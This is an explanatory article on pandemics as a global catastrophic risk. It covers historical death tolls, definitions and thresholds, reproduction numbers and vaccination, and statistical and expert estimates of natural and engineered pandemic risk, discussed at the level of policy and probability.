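# Pandemics as a global catastrophic risk, and what vaccination and public trust can do about them

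## What makes a pandemic a global catastrophe

A pandemic is an outbreak of infectious disease that spreads across several regions of the world. Most pandemics have had little effect on human population growth or the course of history. A handful killed so many people that historians still argue over whether they helped to bring down empires, and some researchers now ask whether a future one could end civilisation or the human species. They study this question as part of global catastrophic biological risk, which is the risk of a biological event that does sudden, extraordinary damage that governments and others cannot control. The most severe outcome would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

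### The death tolls of past pandemics

COVID-19 is the best measured of the great pandemics, and it killed a much smaller share of the population than the older ones did. Countries reported 7.0 million deaths from it between 2020 and 2023. The World Health Organization's (WHO) *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) gives 22.1 million excess deaths for the same years, or a little under 0.3 per cent of humanity. Excess deaths are those above the number that past trends would predict, so they include unrecorded deaths from the virus and deaths caused by the breakdown of health care. This toll is partly modelled. WHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), which covered only 2020 and 2021, gave a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million, and countries still send WHO a cause of death for only about a third of the people who die each year.

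Records of older pandemics are sparse. *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, Gregory Lewis's review for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts the death toll of the 1918 influenza at 50 to 100 million people, or 2.5 to 5 per cent of everyone alive. That toll is hard to reconcile with the usual estimate that the disease killed about 2.5 per cent of those who caught it. About two billion people were alive at the time, so at that rate everyone would have had to catch it for even 50 million to die. Either the fatality rate was higher, perhaps in countries that kept few records, or the death toll was lower.

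The Black Death killed about 20 to 75 million people in the fourteenth century, or about a tenth of humanity, according to the conservative estimates that 80,000 Hours prefers. More typical estimates run from 75 to 200 million, and many historians believe that it killed half of Europe's population. *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe* tested the European claim with pollen. When half the farmers die, scrub and trees take over the abandoned fields, and pollen preserved in the mud of nearby lakes records the change. The study used pollen data from 261 lakes and wetlands in 19 present-day countries to compare 21 historical regions, and found devastation in some and little or no effect in others. Pollen measures farming directly and population only indirectly, but the result is hard to reconcile with half the population dying in every region.

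Historians disagree most widely about the Justinianic Plague, which struck the Eastern Roman (Byzantine) Empire in 541. According to *Modeling the Justinianic Plague*, maximalists hold that it killed between a quarter and half of the empire's people within a few years, or 15 to 100 million. Their opponents think these figures are exaggerated, and point to inscriptions and lake pollen that show no great demographic break. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* repeats the high range and puts the loss at about 19 per cent of the world's population. 80,000 Hours gives about 6 million for the initial outbreak, or 3 per cent. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* describes how the researcher Luke Muehlhauser reached a similar figure, 5.6 million, by taking an estimate that a fifth of Constantinople died and applying it to the whole empire. This too may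 be high, because the plague may have killed a smaller share of people in the countryside than in a crowded port. The maximalists' upper figure is even more doubtful, because if 100 million deaths were half of the empire, the empire had 200 million inhabitants, which is roughly the population of the entire world on 80,000 Hours' numbers.

Local death rates were higher still in the Americas after European contact, where people had no immunity to smallpox or measles because they had never been exposed to them. 80,000 Hours reports that Mexico lost about 80 per cent of its native population over the sixteenth century, largely to disease, and that some other groups may have lost as much as 98 per cent. *Assessing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Watson, 2018) puts the toll at up to 90 per cent of the affected populations. Lewis judges that the world population changed comparatively little,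 since the Americas held a small part of it. That judgement depends on how many people lived in the Americas in 1492, for which there is no census.

Lewis suspects that academic incentives inflate estimates of historical death tolls, and does not regard any of these older cases as a global catastrophe in the full sense. The medieval plagues and the American epidemics left whole continents untouched. The 1918 influenza reached almost everywhere, but killed a smaller share of the people it reached. The historical record shows that a disease can kill most of a population and that a disease can spread worldwide, but no known pandemic has done both.

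### Definitions and thresholds

In 2017 Monica Schoch-Spana and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed a working definition of global catastrophic biological risks that much later writing starts from. It covers events in which a biological agent of any origin could lead to "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and the private sector together could not control. The definition requires loss of control but sets no minimum number of deaths. ContagionLive's *A Global Catastrophic Biologic Risk by Any Other Name* presented it as a welcome remedy for a field that had struggled to define its subject.

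The Center also interviewed 44 experts from 11 countries in 2017, but they had no readily shared definition of the term, according to *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues, 2019). Most thought first of the Black Death, the 1918 influenza or the next influenza pandemic. Those who knew the newer biotechnology worried more about engineered pathogens. Schoch-Spana and colleagues warned that the term could divide countries because it usually leaves out the endemic infections that already burden poorer ones.

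Other writers define a global catastrophe by its threat to civilisation. In *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2023), Yassif, Korol and Kane of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, describe events that could severely damage civilisation and perhaps endanger its long-term survival. Lewis takes a similar view and guesses that civilisation is in danger once about 10 per cent of humanity dies, though he admits this figure is highly controversial. Under such a definition, a high death toll may not be enough. In one worst-case model, antibiotic resistance kills 100 million people over 35 years, as many as the highest estimate for the 1918 pandemic. Lewis still excludes it because humanity lived without antibiotics for most of its past, and returning to that state would not threaten its future. Deaths spread over 35 years would also not count as sudden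 under the Johns Hopkins definition.

Estimating the probability of a global catastrophe requires a numerical threshold for what counts as one, and at least five are in use. The table compares them with the current world population of about 8.3 billion.

| Threshold | What it would mean today | Past pandemics that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of humanity | 83 million deaths | The Black Death and 1918 influenza; the Justinianic Plague, unless the sceptics are right |
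| 100 million deaths | 1.2% of humanity | The Black Death, on high estimates; 1918 influenza and the Justinianic Plague, only on the very highest |
| 10% of humanity within five years | 830 million deaths | The Black Death, perhaps |
| 5 billion deaths | 60% of humanity | None |
| Extinction | Fewer than 5,000 survivors, in one common version | None |

Watson gave the Johns Hopkins shorthand as the 1918 pandemic or anything more severe, which falls near the top two rows. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, focused on the bottom row, extinction, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. In two of their models, they estimate the chance of an event in the row above, one that kills 5 billion people, and then assume that one in ten such events would lead to extinction. On that assumption, even if a pandemic killed most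 people, the survivors would usually recover.

Two estimates can therefore lie far apart without any disagreement about disease. The clearest demonstration comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, sets out the answers. For pathogens that nobody has engineered, the median superforecaster gave a 3.63 per cent chance that one would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100. For 10 per cent of humanity the figure was 1 per cent, and for extinction 0.0018 per cent. The same group, looking at the same century, produced numbers that differ by a factor of two thousand. (The organisers put the two graver questions in a separate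 survey without discussion, for fear that written arguments would spread dangerous ideas, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.)

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts to estimate what fraction of pandemics that kill 1 per cent of humanity would grow to kill 10 per cent. It multiplies the forecasters' yearly chance of a 1 per cent pandemic by an unknown fraction, *c*, and finds the value of *c* that reproduces their chance of a 10 per cent catastrophe by 2100. That value is 0.16 for superforecasters and 0.12 for experts, or about one in six and one in eight. The calculation assumes that the fraction stays the same as biotechnology advances, but engineered pathogens might well change it.

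Estimates also differ in their dates and wording. Williams points out that estimates of extinction by 2100, a population fall of more than 95 per cent by 2100, and existential catastrophe by 2120 commonly appear side by side. Estimates that count only deaths from the disease will also miss deaths from its indirect effects. *No Place to Hide?* describes how a severe pandemic could leave hospitals and power stations without staff, break supply chains and cause famine, so that more people die of the collapse than of the infection.

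### Natural, accidental and deliberate origins

A natural pandemic begins with spillover, when a pathogen crosses from animals to people. An accidental one begins with an escape from a laboratory, and a deliberate one with an intentional release. *The vital importance of a web of prevention for effective biosafety* explains that each origin has its own defences: public health measures against spillover, laboratory safety rules against accidents, and disarmament and security measures against attack.

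A pandemic's origin can be difficult or impossible to establish afterwards. A joint study by WHO and China in 2021 rated the arrival of the COVID-19 virus through an intermediate animal as likely to very likely and a laboratory incident as extremely unlikely. Many scientists thought the report raised more questions than it answered, and the origin is still disputed. Other laboratory accidents and weapons incidents are less disputed examples of human error and intent. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* catalogues four decades of them, starting in the year the treaty banning biological weapons took effect.

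Whether a pathogen is engineered does not determine how it gets out, since a laboratory can accidentally release an altered virus and an attacker can deliberately release an unaltered one. Scientists have built polio, the 1918 influenza strain and horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from their published genetic sequences, so an attacker would not necessarily need an existing sample. The forecasting tournament's questions separated engineered from non-engineered pathogens, and its results label the non-engineered group "natural", even though that group would include a terrorist's release of ordinary smallpox.

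### How far a disease spreads and how many it kills

A pandemic's toll depends mostly on two quantities. The basic reproduction number (R0) is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. With an R0 of 3, one case leads to 3 more, then 9, then 27, and the tenth round of infection brings about 59,000 new cases. The effective reproduction number is that average after accounting for immunity and precautions, and an outbreak shrinks when this number falls below 1.

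If a share *p* of the population is immune and people mix at random, each case infects R0 × (1 − *p*) others. This number falls below 1 once *p* exceeds 1 − 1/R0, the herd immunity threshold. For an R0 of 3, the threshold is two thirds, because with two thirds of people immune, each case infects one other person instead of three. In *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023) cite an R0 of about 2.8 for early COVID-19 and 3.5 to 6 for smallpox, which correspond to thresholds of 64 per cent and 71 to 83 per cent. Real populations depart from the formula because people do not mix at random and immunity can fade.

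An unchecked outbreak continues past the herd immunity threshold because people who are already infected keep infecting others. In the simplest model, a disease with an R0 of 3 ends up infecting about 94 per cent of the population.

The infection fatality rate is the share of infected people who die. It is usually lower than the fatality rate among known cases, because mild infections go unrecorded. Multiplying it by the share of people infected gives the share of the population killed. If a disease infects half of humanity, it must kill 2 per cent of the infected to cross the 1 per cent threshold above, and 20 per cent to cross the 10 per cent threshold. COVID-19 had infected most people by the end of 2022 and killed about 0.25 per cent of humanity, according to Gopal and colleagues. Smallpox killed about 30 per cent of its patients and spread more readily than early COVID-19 did.

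It also matters when patients become infectious. Smallpox patients did not pass on the virus until they had symptoms, as Watson notes, so health workers could find and isolate them. People with influenza can infect others before they feel ill, which makes an outbreak much harder to contain at the same R0.

### Where vaccination and trust come in

A vaccine can make more of a population immune without the deaths that infection would cause, but only if it exists in time, supplies reach people, and people accept it. The smallpox vaccine met all three conditions. It was more than a century old when WHO began its eradication campaign, a forked needle let tens of thousands of workers with little training give it from house to house, and enough people accepted it. When a single imported case set off a small cluster in New York in 1947, about 2.5 million people got vaccinated.

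Vaccination against a new disease has to wait until a vaccine is developed. Gopal and colleagues calculate that it took 586 days to develop COVID-19 vaccines and deliver them to a billion people. That was about one person in eight, while the simple formula for herd immunity called for nearly two in three.

Against a disease with an R0 of 3, a vaccine that blocked every infection would still keep an outbreak from growing if a third of the population refused it. If the vaccine blocks 80 per cent of infections, coverage has to reach 83 per cent, so only about one person in six can refuse. At 60 per cent, the outbreak can grow even if everyone is vaccinated. Vaccine hesitancy, the delay or refusal of vaccination although it is available, can therefore determine whether an outbreak shrinks or grows, and the margin narrows as the disease becomes more contagious. Coverage can be too low even when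 a vaccine is long established. Scientific American (2026) reported from WHO's latest statistics that measles vaccination worldwide remains below the level that prevents outbreaks.

Public trust also matters before vaccines arrive, because the effective reproduction number then depends on whether people isolate, wear masks and stay at home when officials ask them to. Gopal and colleagues judge that COVID-19 showed how hard it is to contain a pandemic when a substantial part of the population does not believe that it poses a threat.

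## How likely a natural pandemic is, from the historical record

Severe pandemics are too rare for researchers to estimate their probability by counting past ones. Instead, researchers collect data on epidemics of all sizes, measure how quickly epidemics become rarer as size increases, and extend that pattern to severe pandemics. Marani, Katul and colleagues published one of the most widely reported estimates of this kind in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021). In 2023 they corrected an error that had more than doubled their estimate of the probability of severe pandemics, but the old figures still circulate.

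### Four centuries of epidemics

The estimate uses 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. Marani and colleagues stopped at 1945 because vaccines and effective treatments ended many later epidemics, and they wanted to measure epidemics that medicine did not stop. They counted overlapping outbreaks of the same disease as one epidemic. Death tolls are known for 182 of the 395, and another 108 killed fewer than 10,000 people each. Only dates and durations are known for the remaining 105, which the researchers assumed were small. Starting in 1600 leaves out the Black Death, the Justinianic Plague and the epidemics of sixteenth-century Mexico.

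They ranked epidemics by intensity, which is the number of deaths divided by the world population and by the epidemic's length in years. For the 1918 influenza, they assumed 32 million deaths over three years in a world of nearly two billion people. That gives 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year, the highest intensity in the data. (With 50 million deaths, the low end of 80,000 Hours' range, it would be about 9.) Intensity is mathematically convenient because it has no upper limit, whereas a death toll cannot exceed the world population. It also ranks a slow epidemic below a fast one that kills the same number of people.

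The intensities fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a curve that statisticians often use for floods and other extremes. It gives the chance, H, that an epidemic reaches an intensity of *i* or more once it has begun:

H(i) = (1 − p₀) × (1 + ξ(i − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The threshold μ is 0.001 deaths per thousand people per year, or about 8,000 deaths a year in today's world population. The share of epidemics below that threshold, p₀, is 0.62. The scale parameter σ is 0.0113 deaths per thousand per year. The shape parameter ξ is 1.40, and a larger ξ means that the probability falls more slowly as intensity rises.

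For the 1918 intensity, i − μ is 5.699. Dividing by σ gives 504, multiplying by ξ gives 706, and adding 1 gives 707. Raising 707 to the power −1/1.40 gives 0.0092. Multiplying that by the 38 per cent of epidemics above the threshold gives 0.0035, so an epidemic has about a 0.35 per cent chance of matching 1918. At this end of the curve, doubling the intensity reduces the probability by only about 39 per cent. Marani and colleagues refitted the curve 10,000 times, each time altering every intensity at random by up to half, and its shape held. That test covers errors in the recorded tolls but not unrecorded epidemics.

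The yearly risk also depends on *n*, the number of epidemics that begin each year. The chance that none of them reaches intensity *i* is (1 − H)ⁿ, so for rare events the yearly risk is roughly *n* times H. The usual methods assume that *n* is constant, but in these records it varied ninefold. Marani and colleagues therefore held the curve fixed and took *n* from successive twenty-year windows. For 2000 to 2019, the chance of an epidemic as intense as 1918's is 1 in 879 per year (95 per cent confidence interval 1 in 730 to 1 in 1,081). According to the formula, that risk implies about one new epidemic every three years.

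The same calculation gives 1 in 181 for the time of the 1918 pandemic. Over the whole period the yearly risk ranged from 0.11 to 0.89 per cent, so the present risk is at the very bottom of the range. A conventional model with a constant rate gives 1 in 235. The present estimate is therefore low because there were few epidemics in the last two decades, and it would not stay low if their number rose to the historical average.

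### The 2 per cent and 38 per cent figures

The original paper's two famous estimates are a chance of about 2 per cent a year of a pandemic like COVID-19 and a 38 per cent chance of living through one, but they refer to pandemics of different severity. The first is based on the deaths that countries had recorded by mid-2021, about 2.5 million a year, which gives an intensity of 0.33 deaths per thousand people a year. Marani and colleagues originally calculated that a pandemic of this intensity would recur every 59 years on average, a chance of 1.7 per cent a year.

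The second accounts for the deaths that lockdowns, contact tracing and quarantine prevented. One modelling study suggested that some countries would have had up to eight times as many deaths without these measures. Marani and colleagues applied that factor to the whole world, which gave an intensity of 2.63 and a recurrence time of 209 years. The chance of at least one such event in a 100-year lifetime is 1 − (1 − 1/209)¹⁰⁰, or 38 per cent.

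In 2021 ITIJ's *Study reveals likelihood of further pandemics is increasing* combined the two, reporting that a 2 per cent yearly risk meant a 38 per cent chance for someone born in 2000 "by now". The mistake is easy to miss because 2 per cent a year gives a similar figure, 35 per cent, over 21 years. Over a century it would give 87 per cent. The Week's *Next major pandemic will hit 'by 2080 at the latest'* treated the 59-year average as a deadline. Even with that average, there would be a 36 per cent chance of 59 years passing without such a pandemic.

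Both numbers are now out of date. In *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)* (2021), the researchers note that a revised version of their code corrects an error and changes the probabilities. The journal published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) in March of that year.

| Event | Intensity (deaths per thousand per year) | Average recurrence, original | Average recurrence, corrected |
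|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, recorded deaths | 0.33 | 59 years | 129 years |
| COVID-19 without precautions | 2.63 | 209 years | 523 years |
| 1918 influenza | 5.7 | 400 years | 879 years |

The yearly chance of another COVID-19, measured by recorded deaths, falls to about 0.8 per cent, and the lifetime chance of the more severe version falls to 17 per cent. The corrected paper's summary box still gives 38 per cent, which may be one reason people still cite that figure. Using WHO's estimate of 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 instead of recorded deaths gives an intensity of about 0.95. On the same curve, a pandemic of that intensity would recur roughly every 250 years.

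### Simulated pandemics and rising spillover

A newer estimate of the risk is several times higher. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues distrust curves fitted only to the historical record, because it is sparse, misses many deaths and hides trends. They instead simulate many possible outbreaks, as insurers do for hurricanes, using assumptions about how often viruses jump from animals to people and how people travel. They find a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year of an event as deadly as COVID-19, or one every 33 to 50 years on average.

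In the simulations, respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, compared with 26,000 for haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. Most years have far fewer deaths than the average, and a few have vastly more. For comparison, a pandemic that killed the same share of people as the 1918 influenza would now kill 200 to 400 million, so one such pandemic a century would alone average 2 to 4 million deaths a year. Madhav and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound because the figures exclude laboratory accidents, deliberate attacks, bacteria, diseases carried by insects and unknown pathogens.

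The two approaches also differ on whether the present is unusually safe. Madhav and colleagues cite several studies that find epidemics becoming more frequent and more severe, especially those that begin with spillover from animals. The growth is exponential for one group of high-priority viruses. Madhav and colleagues expect deforestation and climate change to bring people into contact with more animal hosts, while air travel spreads an outbreak before anyone detects it. In 2003, for example, one guest at a Hong Kong hotel infected ten others with SARS, and six of those flew to five countries.

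Marani and colleagues accept that new diseases emerged more often between 1940 and 2000, and calculate what would happen if their estimated rate tripled. A pandemic as intense as 1918's would then recur every 292 years, and the lifetime chance of a pandemic like an unrestrained COVID-19 would rise from 17 to 44 per cent. It is hard to judge how much of the increase in new diseases is real, because laboratories now identify small outbreaks that would once have gone unnoticed. If spillover is rising, an estimate based on the rate from 2000 to 2019 will be too low for the coming decades.

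### The dispute over the worst cases

Estimates for events like COVID-19 stay within the range of past experience, but the estimated likelihood of a pandemic that kills a tenth or half of humanity depends on the tail of the distribution, the part that describes the largest events.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that killed more than 1,000 people each. They fitted the same type of curve to the 25 that killed more than about 200,000, using total deaths instead of intensity, and found a shape parameter of 1.62. With a tail that fat, an event twice as deadly is about 65 per cent as likely. Each doubling of the toll therefore adds more to the expected number of deaths than the one before, so the mean is infinite. The average of past epidemics is a poor guide to future ones because it jumps whenever a new record occurs.

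No disease can kill an infinite number of people, so Cirillo and Taleb stretch the scale before fitting the curve. They replace each toll *y* with a "dual" value,

z = L − H × log((H − y)/(H − L))

where L is the smallest toll in the data and H is now the world population, 7.7 billion. The change is negligible for any epidemic on record: the Black Death's 137.5 million becomes 138.7 million. But half of humanity becomes 5.3 billion, and the whole of humanity becomes infinity. They fit the fat tail to *z* and convert the result back, which gives a finite average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above 200,000. The simple average of the same epidemics is 13.9 million.

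They conclude from this that governments should prepare for the extremes, as Dutch engineers build dykes for the highest sea level rather than the average. They also argue that it is a mistake to compare pandemic deaths with deaths from car accidents or falls, because accidents, unlike infections, don't spread from one person to another.

The conclusion about the extremes is firmer than the estimate of 1.62, which has a standard error of 0.52. A value below 1, which would make the mean finite, is quite possible. Cirillo and Taleb varied every death toll by up to 20 per cent and found little change, but historians' estimates differ by far more than that. The data list 62.5 million deaths for the Justinianic Plague, about ten times the figure that 80,000 Hours prefers. Cirillo and Taleb also removed up to seven epidemics at random, and the shape parameter stayed above 1.

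Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the 72 epidemics and found that a truncated log-normal distribution also fits them. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve, and the probability of extreme events eventually falls faster than under any power law, the type of tail that Cirillo and Taleb found. Corral generated artificial epidemics from the log-normal and ran Cirillo and Taleb's diagnostic checks on them, and the results looked the same as those for the real data. A power law adequately described the 21 largest real epidemics, but it often adequately described the largest artificial ones too. The tail also seemed to get thinner as he raised the cut-off to include only larger events, which should not happen with a true power law.

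Corral also objects to the list of epidemics, most of which comes from Wikipedia. It includes only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but 11 that began after 2007. He quickly found ten missing Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people. The list favours famous disasters, and removing entries at random cannot correct that bias.

The pure power law and Corral's log-normal are much more alike over possible death tolls than their averages suggest. For an epidemic that has already killed a million people, the average final toll is infinite under the power law and 109 million under the log-normal. But neither distribution has an upper limit, and with Corral's parameters, more than half of the log-normal average comes from epidemics that would kill more people than exist. The table gives the chance that an epidemic with a million deaths goes on to reach each level,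 calculated from the published parameters.

| Final toll | Cirillo and Taleb, dual power law | Corral, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 7.5% | 7.6% |
| A tenth of humanity | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Half of humanity | 0.65% | 0.35% |

The models' estimates differ by less than a factor of two even for a pandemic that kills half of humanity, so the log-normal's thinner tail offers little reassurance. Corral himself warns that the risks under a log-normal can be enormous.

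In a later paper, *Moments of undersampled distributions*, Corral (2024) criticises the dual transformation because nothing in the biology of epidemics favours it over other ways of stretching the scale, and because it concentrates probability just below the total population. Under it, nearly half of the pandemics that kill more than 50 per cent of humanity would also kill more than 90 per cent. Corral tried several other, equally arbitrary ways of limiting the death toll, and the average for epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths ranged from 2.7 to 29.9 million. Corral could not tell from the 72 epidemics which model was right, because the models differ only at tolls that no epidemic has reached.

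The analysis by intensity has the same weakness. In an early conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of the world's people would recur in less than 12,000 years, assuming a vaccine took one year. With the corrected rate, their formula gives about 22,000 years for one that kills half of humanity within a year. Such a pandemic would be almost 90 times as intense as the 1918 influenza, the most intense event in their data, so the data provide no evidence on whether the curve continues that far.

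The same historical record supports very different estimates. Nine of the epidemics on Cirillo and Taleb's list that began after 1850 have now killed at least a million people each, a rate of about five a century. Combining that rate with the table gives a chance of roughly 8 to 11 per cent per century that a pandemic kills a tenth of humanity. Marani and colleagues' formula gives 1 to 3 per cent, depending on whether the deaths take one year or three. Both estimates might be too high because of modern hospitals, vaccines and public health measures, or too low because of faster travel.

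### Extinction and the fossil record

How long humans have survived is separate evidence about the risk of extinction, and using it doesn't require fitting a curve. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and a species that faced a high natural risk of extinction would probably not have lasted so long. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be (1 − 1/14,000)^200,000, or less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would be about one in ten. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) concludes that the yearly risk from all natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. If the survival of the whole genus *Homo* counts as evidence, the yearly risk is probably below 1 in 870,000.

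The record of survival may be biased, because nobody would be around to study it if humanity had died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this is unlikely to change the result, which also agrees with the extinction rates of other mammals. Over a century, their three limits come to about 1 in 140, 1 in 870 and 1 in 8,700. These limits cover asteroids, volcanoes and unknown natural hazards as well as disease.

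The argument is weaker for the present than for the past. For most of those 200,000 years people lived in small, scattered groups, and a disease that destroyed one group could not easily reach the rest. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses this problem in *The Precipice* (2020) and puts the risk of existential catastrophe from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000 over the century to about 2120. People now live more densely and travel more, but they also have medicine and public health, and Ord does not know which change matters more. He reasons that if the past risk was below 1 in 2,000 per century, it must have grown at least twentyfold to reach 1 per cent now, which he finds unlikely. He thinks most of the remaining danger comes from a collapse of civilisation that survivors never reverse. The fossil record cannot be used to limit the risk of such a collapse, because civilisation did not exist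 for nearly all of the period.

Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, objects that Ord never shows how he arrived at 1 in 10,000. He argues that probabilities can be far smaller than that, and that the evidence Ord cites mostly points to resilience. Societies recovered from the Black Death, and disease has caused only one confirmed extinction of a mammal, a rat on Christmas Island. Thorstad adds that nobody believes 10,000 repetitions of COVID-19 would produce even one existential catastrophe.

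A reader of the essay replied that Thorstad's example should not repeat COVID-19, because its infection fatality rate was far below 5 per cent and the danger comes from natural pandemics that might be much more lethal. The reader suggested imagining 10,000 new pandemics drawn from everything nature could produce, then asking how many would kill more than half of those infected and what would happen then. This answers Thorstad's example, but not the main objection. Another reader agreed that these were the right questions, but pointed out that Thorstad's complaint was that Ord had not addressed them.

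Ord's estimate is for a century, not a single pandemic, so the thought experiment must also account for the number of pandemics in a century. According to *Global health 2050*, at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks occurred between the 1918 influenza and COVID-19. If we include those two and assume eight per century, Ord's figure implies that about one natural pandemic in 80,000 ends in existential catastrophe.

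Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 would follow if a pandemic that kills half of humanity came once in 22,000 years, a chance of about 0.45 per cent per century, and about one in 45 such pandemics permanently destroyed civilisation. But the 22,000-year figure comes from extending a curve far beyond its data, and there is no past case from which to estimate the one in 45. The median superforecaster's estimate for extinction alone was about a fifth of Ord's. Ord considers natural pandemics a minor part of the danger, with a risk some 300 times smaller than that from engineered ones.

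## How likely an engineered pandemic is, from expert judgement and models

Nobody has traced a pandemic to an engineered pathogen, meaning one that people have altered or made. Unlike with natural epidemics, researchers therefore have no past cases to fit a curve to. Some ask experts and forecasters for a probability, and others calculate one by multiplying assumed figures for accidents, attackers and technology. Their estimates of the chance that an engineered pandemic destroys humanity or civilisation within about a century range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 30.

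### The record of attacks

The closest historical record is of much smaller attacks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a review that found 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014, many of them hoaxes or threats. The only one of the 42 terrorist incidents to kill anyone was the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States. Governments have done more harm, and historians count 18 known or possible uses of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000. One Japanese attack on China started an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. Eighteen uses in 85 years works out to about a 20 per cent chance of biological warfare each year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie halve this because many of the cases come from wars between great powers, which are infrequent.

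The historical record does not show why biological attacks have been so rare and so small. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the Georgetown University researcher Steph Batalis counts fewer than a couple of dozen attacks in history, too few to tell whether attackers lack knowledge or something else holds them back. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, so many people have relevant skills and evidently don't want to use them for attacks. If the few people who do want to attack mostly lack the skills, technology that spreads those skills could push the risk well above its historical rate. Much of the disagreement about engineered pandemics is about how far that will happen.

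### Three estimates from 2017

Millett and Snyder-Beattie made three rough estimates of the risk of extinction, each by a different method. One used a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford, where the organisers asked participants how likely various disasters were before 2100. The median estimate was a 2 per cent chance of human extinction from an engineered pandemic and a 0.05 per cent chance from a natural one. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, 2 per cent comes to about 1 in 4,600 a year. The participants had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, and nobody had checked how well they judged probabilities.

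Another estimate starts from laboratory accidents. In 2015 the consultancy Gryphon Scientific assessed American research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and put the chance that an accident would start one at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to include deliberate misuse, which Gryphon judged about as serious as accidents. They then multiply by four, on the assumption that a quarter of the world's relevant research takes place in the United States. The result is a 0.016 to 0.8 per cent chance of a pandemic each year. Finally, they assume that one in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to extinction or permanent collapse:

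0.00016 × 0.0001 = 1.6 in 100 million a year

0.008 × 0.0001 = 8 in 10 million a year

There is almost no evidence for the final step, from a pandemic to extinction. Gryphon's modelled outbreaks killed between 4 and 80 million people, and other researchers have suggested up to a billion, still far from extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say their estimate of one in 10,000 is somewhat arbitrary, though they consider it very conservative. The earlier steps matter even if that figure is wrong. If the yearly chance of a pandemic from this research stayed the same for a century, the chance of at least one would be between 1.6 and 55 per cent.

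The last estimate extrapolates from the death tolls of past attacks and wars. Earlier research found that death tolls from chemical and biological terrorism follow a power law, in which the chance that an attack kills more than *x* people is about *x* to the power −0.5. An attack ten times as deadly is about a third as likely. For 5 billion deaths, the formula gives a chance of 1 in 71,000. If there is one attack a year, and one in ten attacks of that size leads to extinction, the yearly risk of extinction is 1.4 in a million.

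The curve for wars falls more slowly, with an exponent of −0.41, so about one war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. A new war begins roughly every two years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that biological weapons would account for a tenth of wars on that scale, and that a tenth of those would end in extinction:

0.5 × 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 5 in 10 million a year

Some of these inputs look too high. The terrorism formula gives every attack at least one casualty, but 41 of the 42 recorded incidents killed nobody, so one attack a year is a high estimate. The data behind the curve also include chemical attacks, which cannot spread from person to person. The largest attacks in the data caused thousands of casualties, so extending the curve to 5 billion assumes that the pattern holds for tolls about a million times as large. On the other hand, past attackers were limited to the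 biology of their time. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that estimates based on history leave out what they regard as the main source of future risk, technology that makes advanced weapons much easier to build.

### Ord's 1 in 30 and the case against it

Toby Ord bases his estimate mainly on that technology. In *The Precipice* he gives a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe in the century to about 2120. That is about 240 times the power-law estimate for terrorism over the same length of time, and 20,000 times the low end of the accident estimate. Ord's figure and the accident estimate both include permanent collapse, so differences in definition explain little of the gap between them.

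Thorstad examines each of Ord's reasons. Ord points out that the cost of sequencing a genome fell by a factor of 10,000 in little more than a decade, that pathogens have escaped even from the most secure laboratories, and that the Soviet weapons programme employed 9,000 scientists. Ord also argues that as more people gain access to a technique, the chance grows that one of them will want to use it for mass murder. His main example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995 and had tried and failed to make an anthrax weapon.

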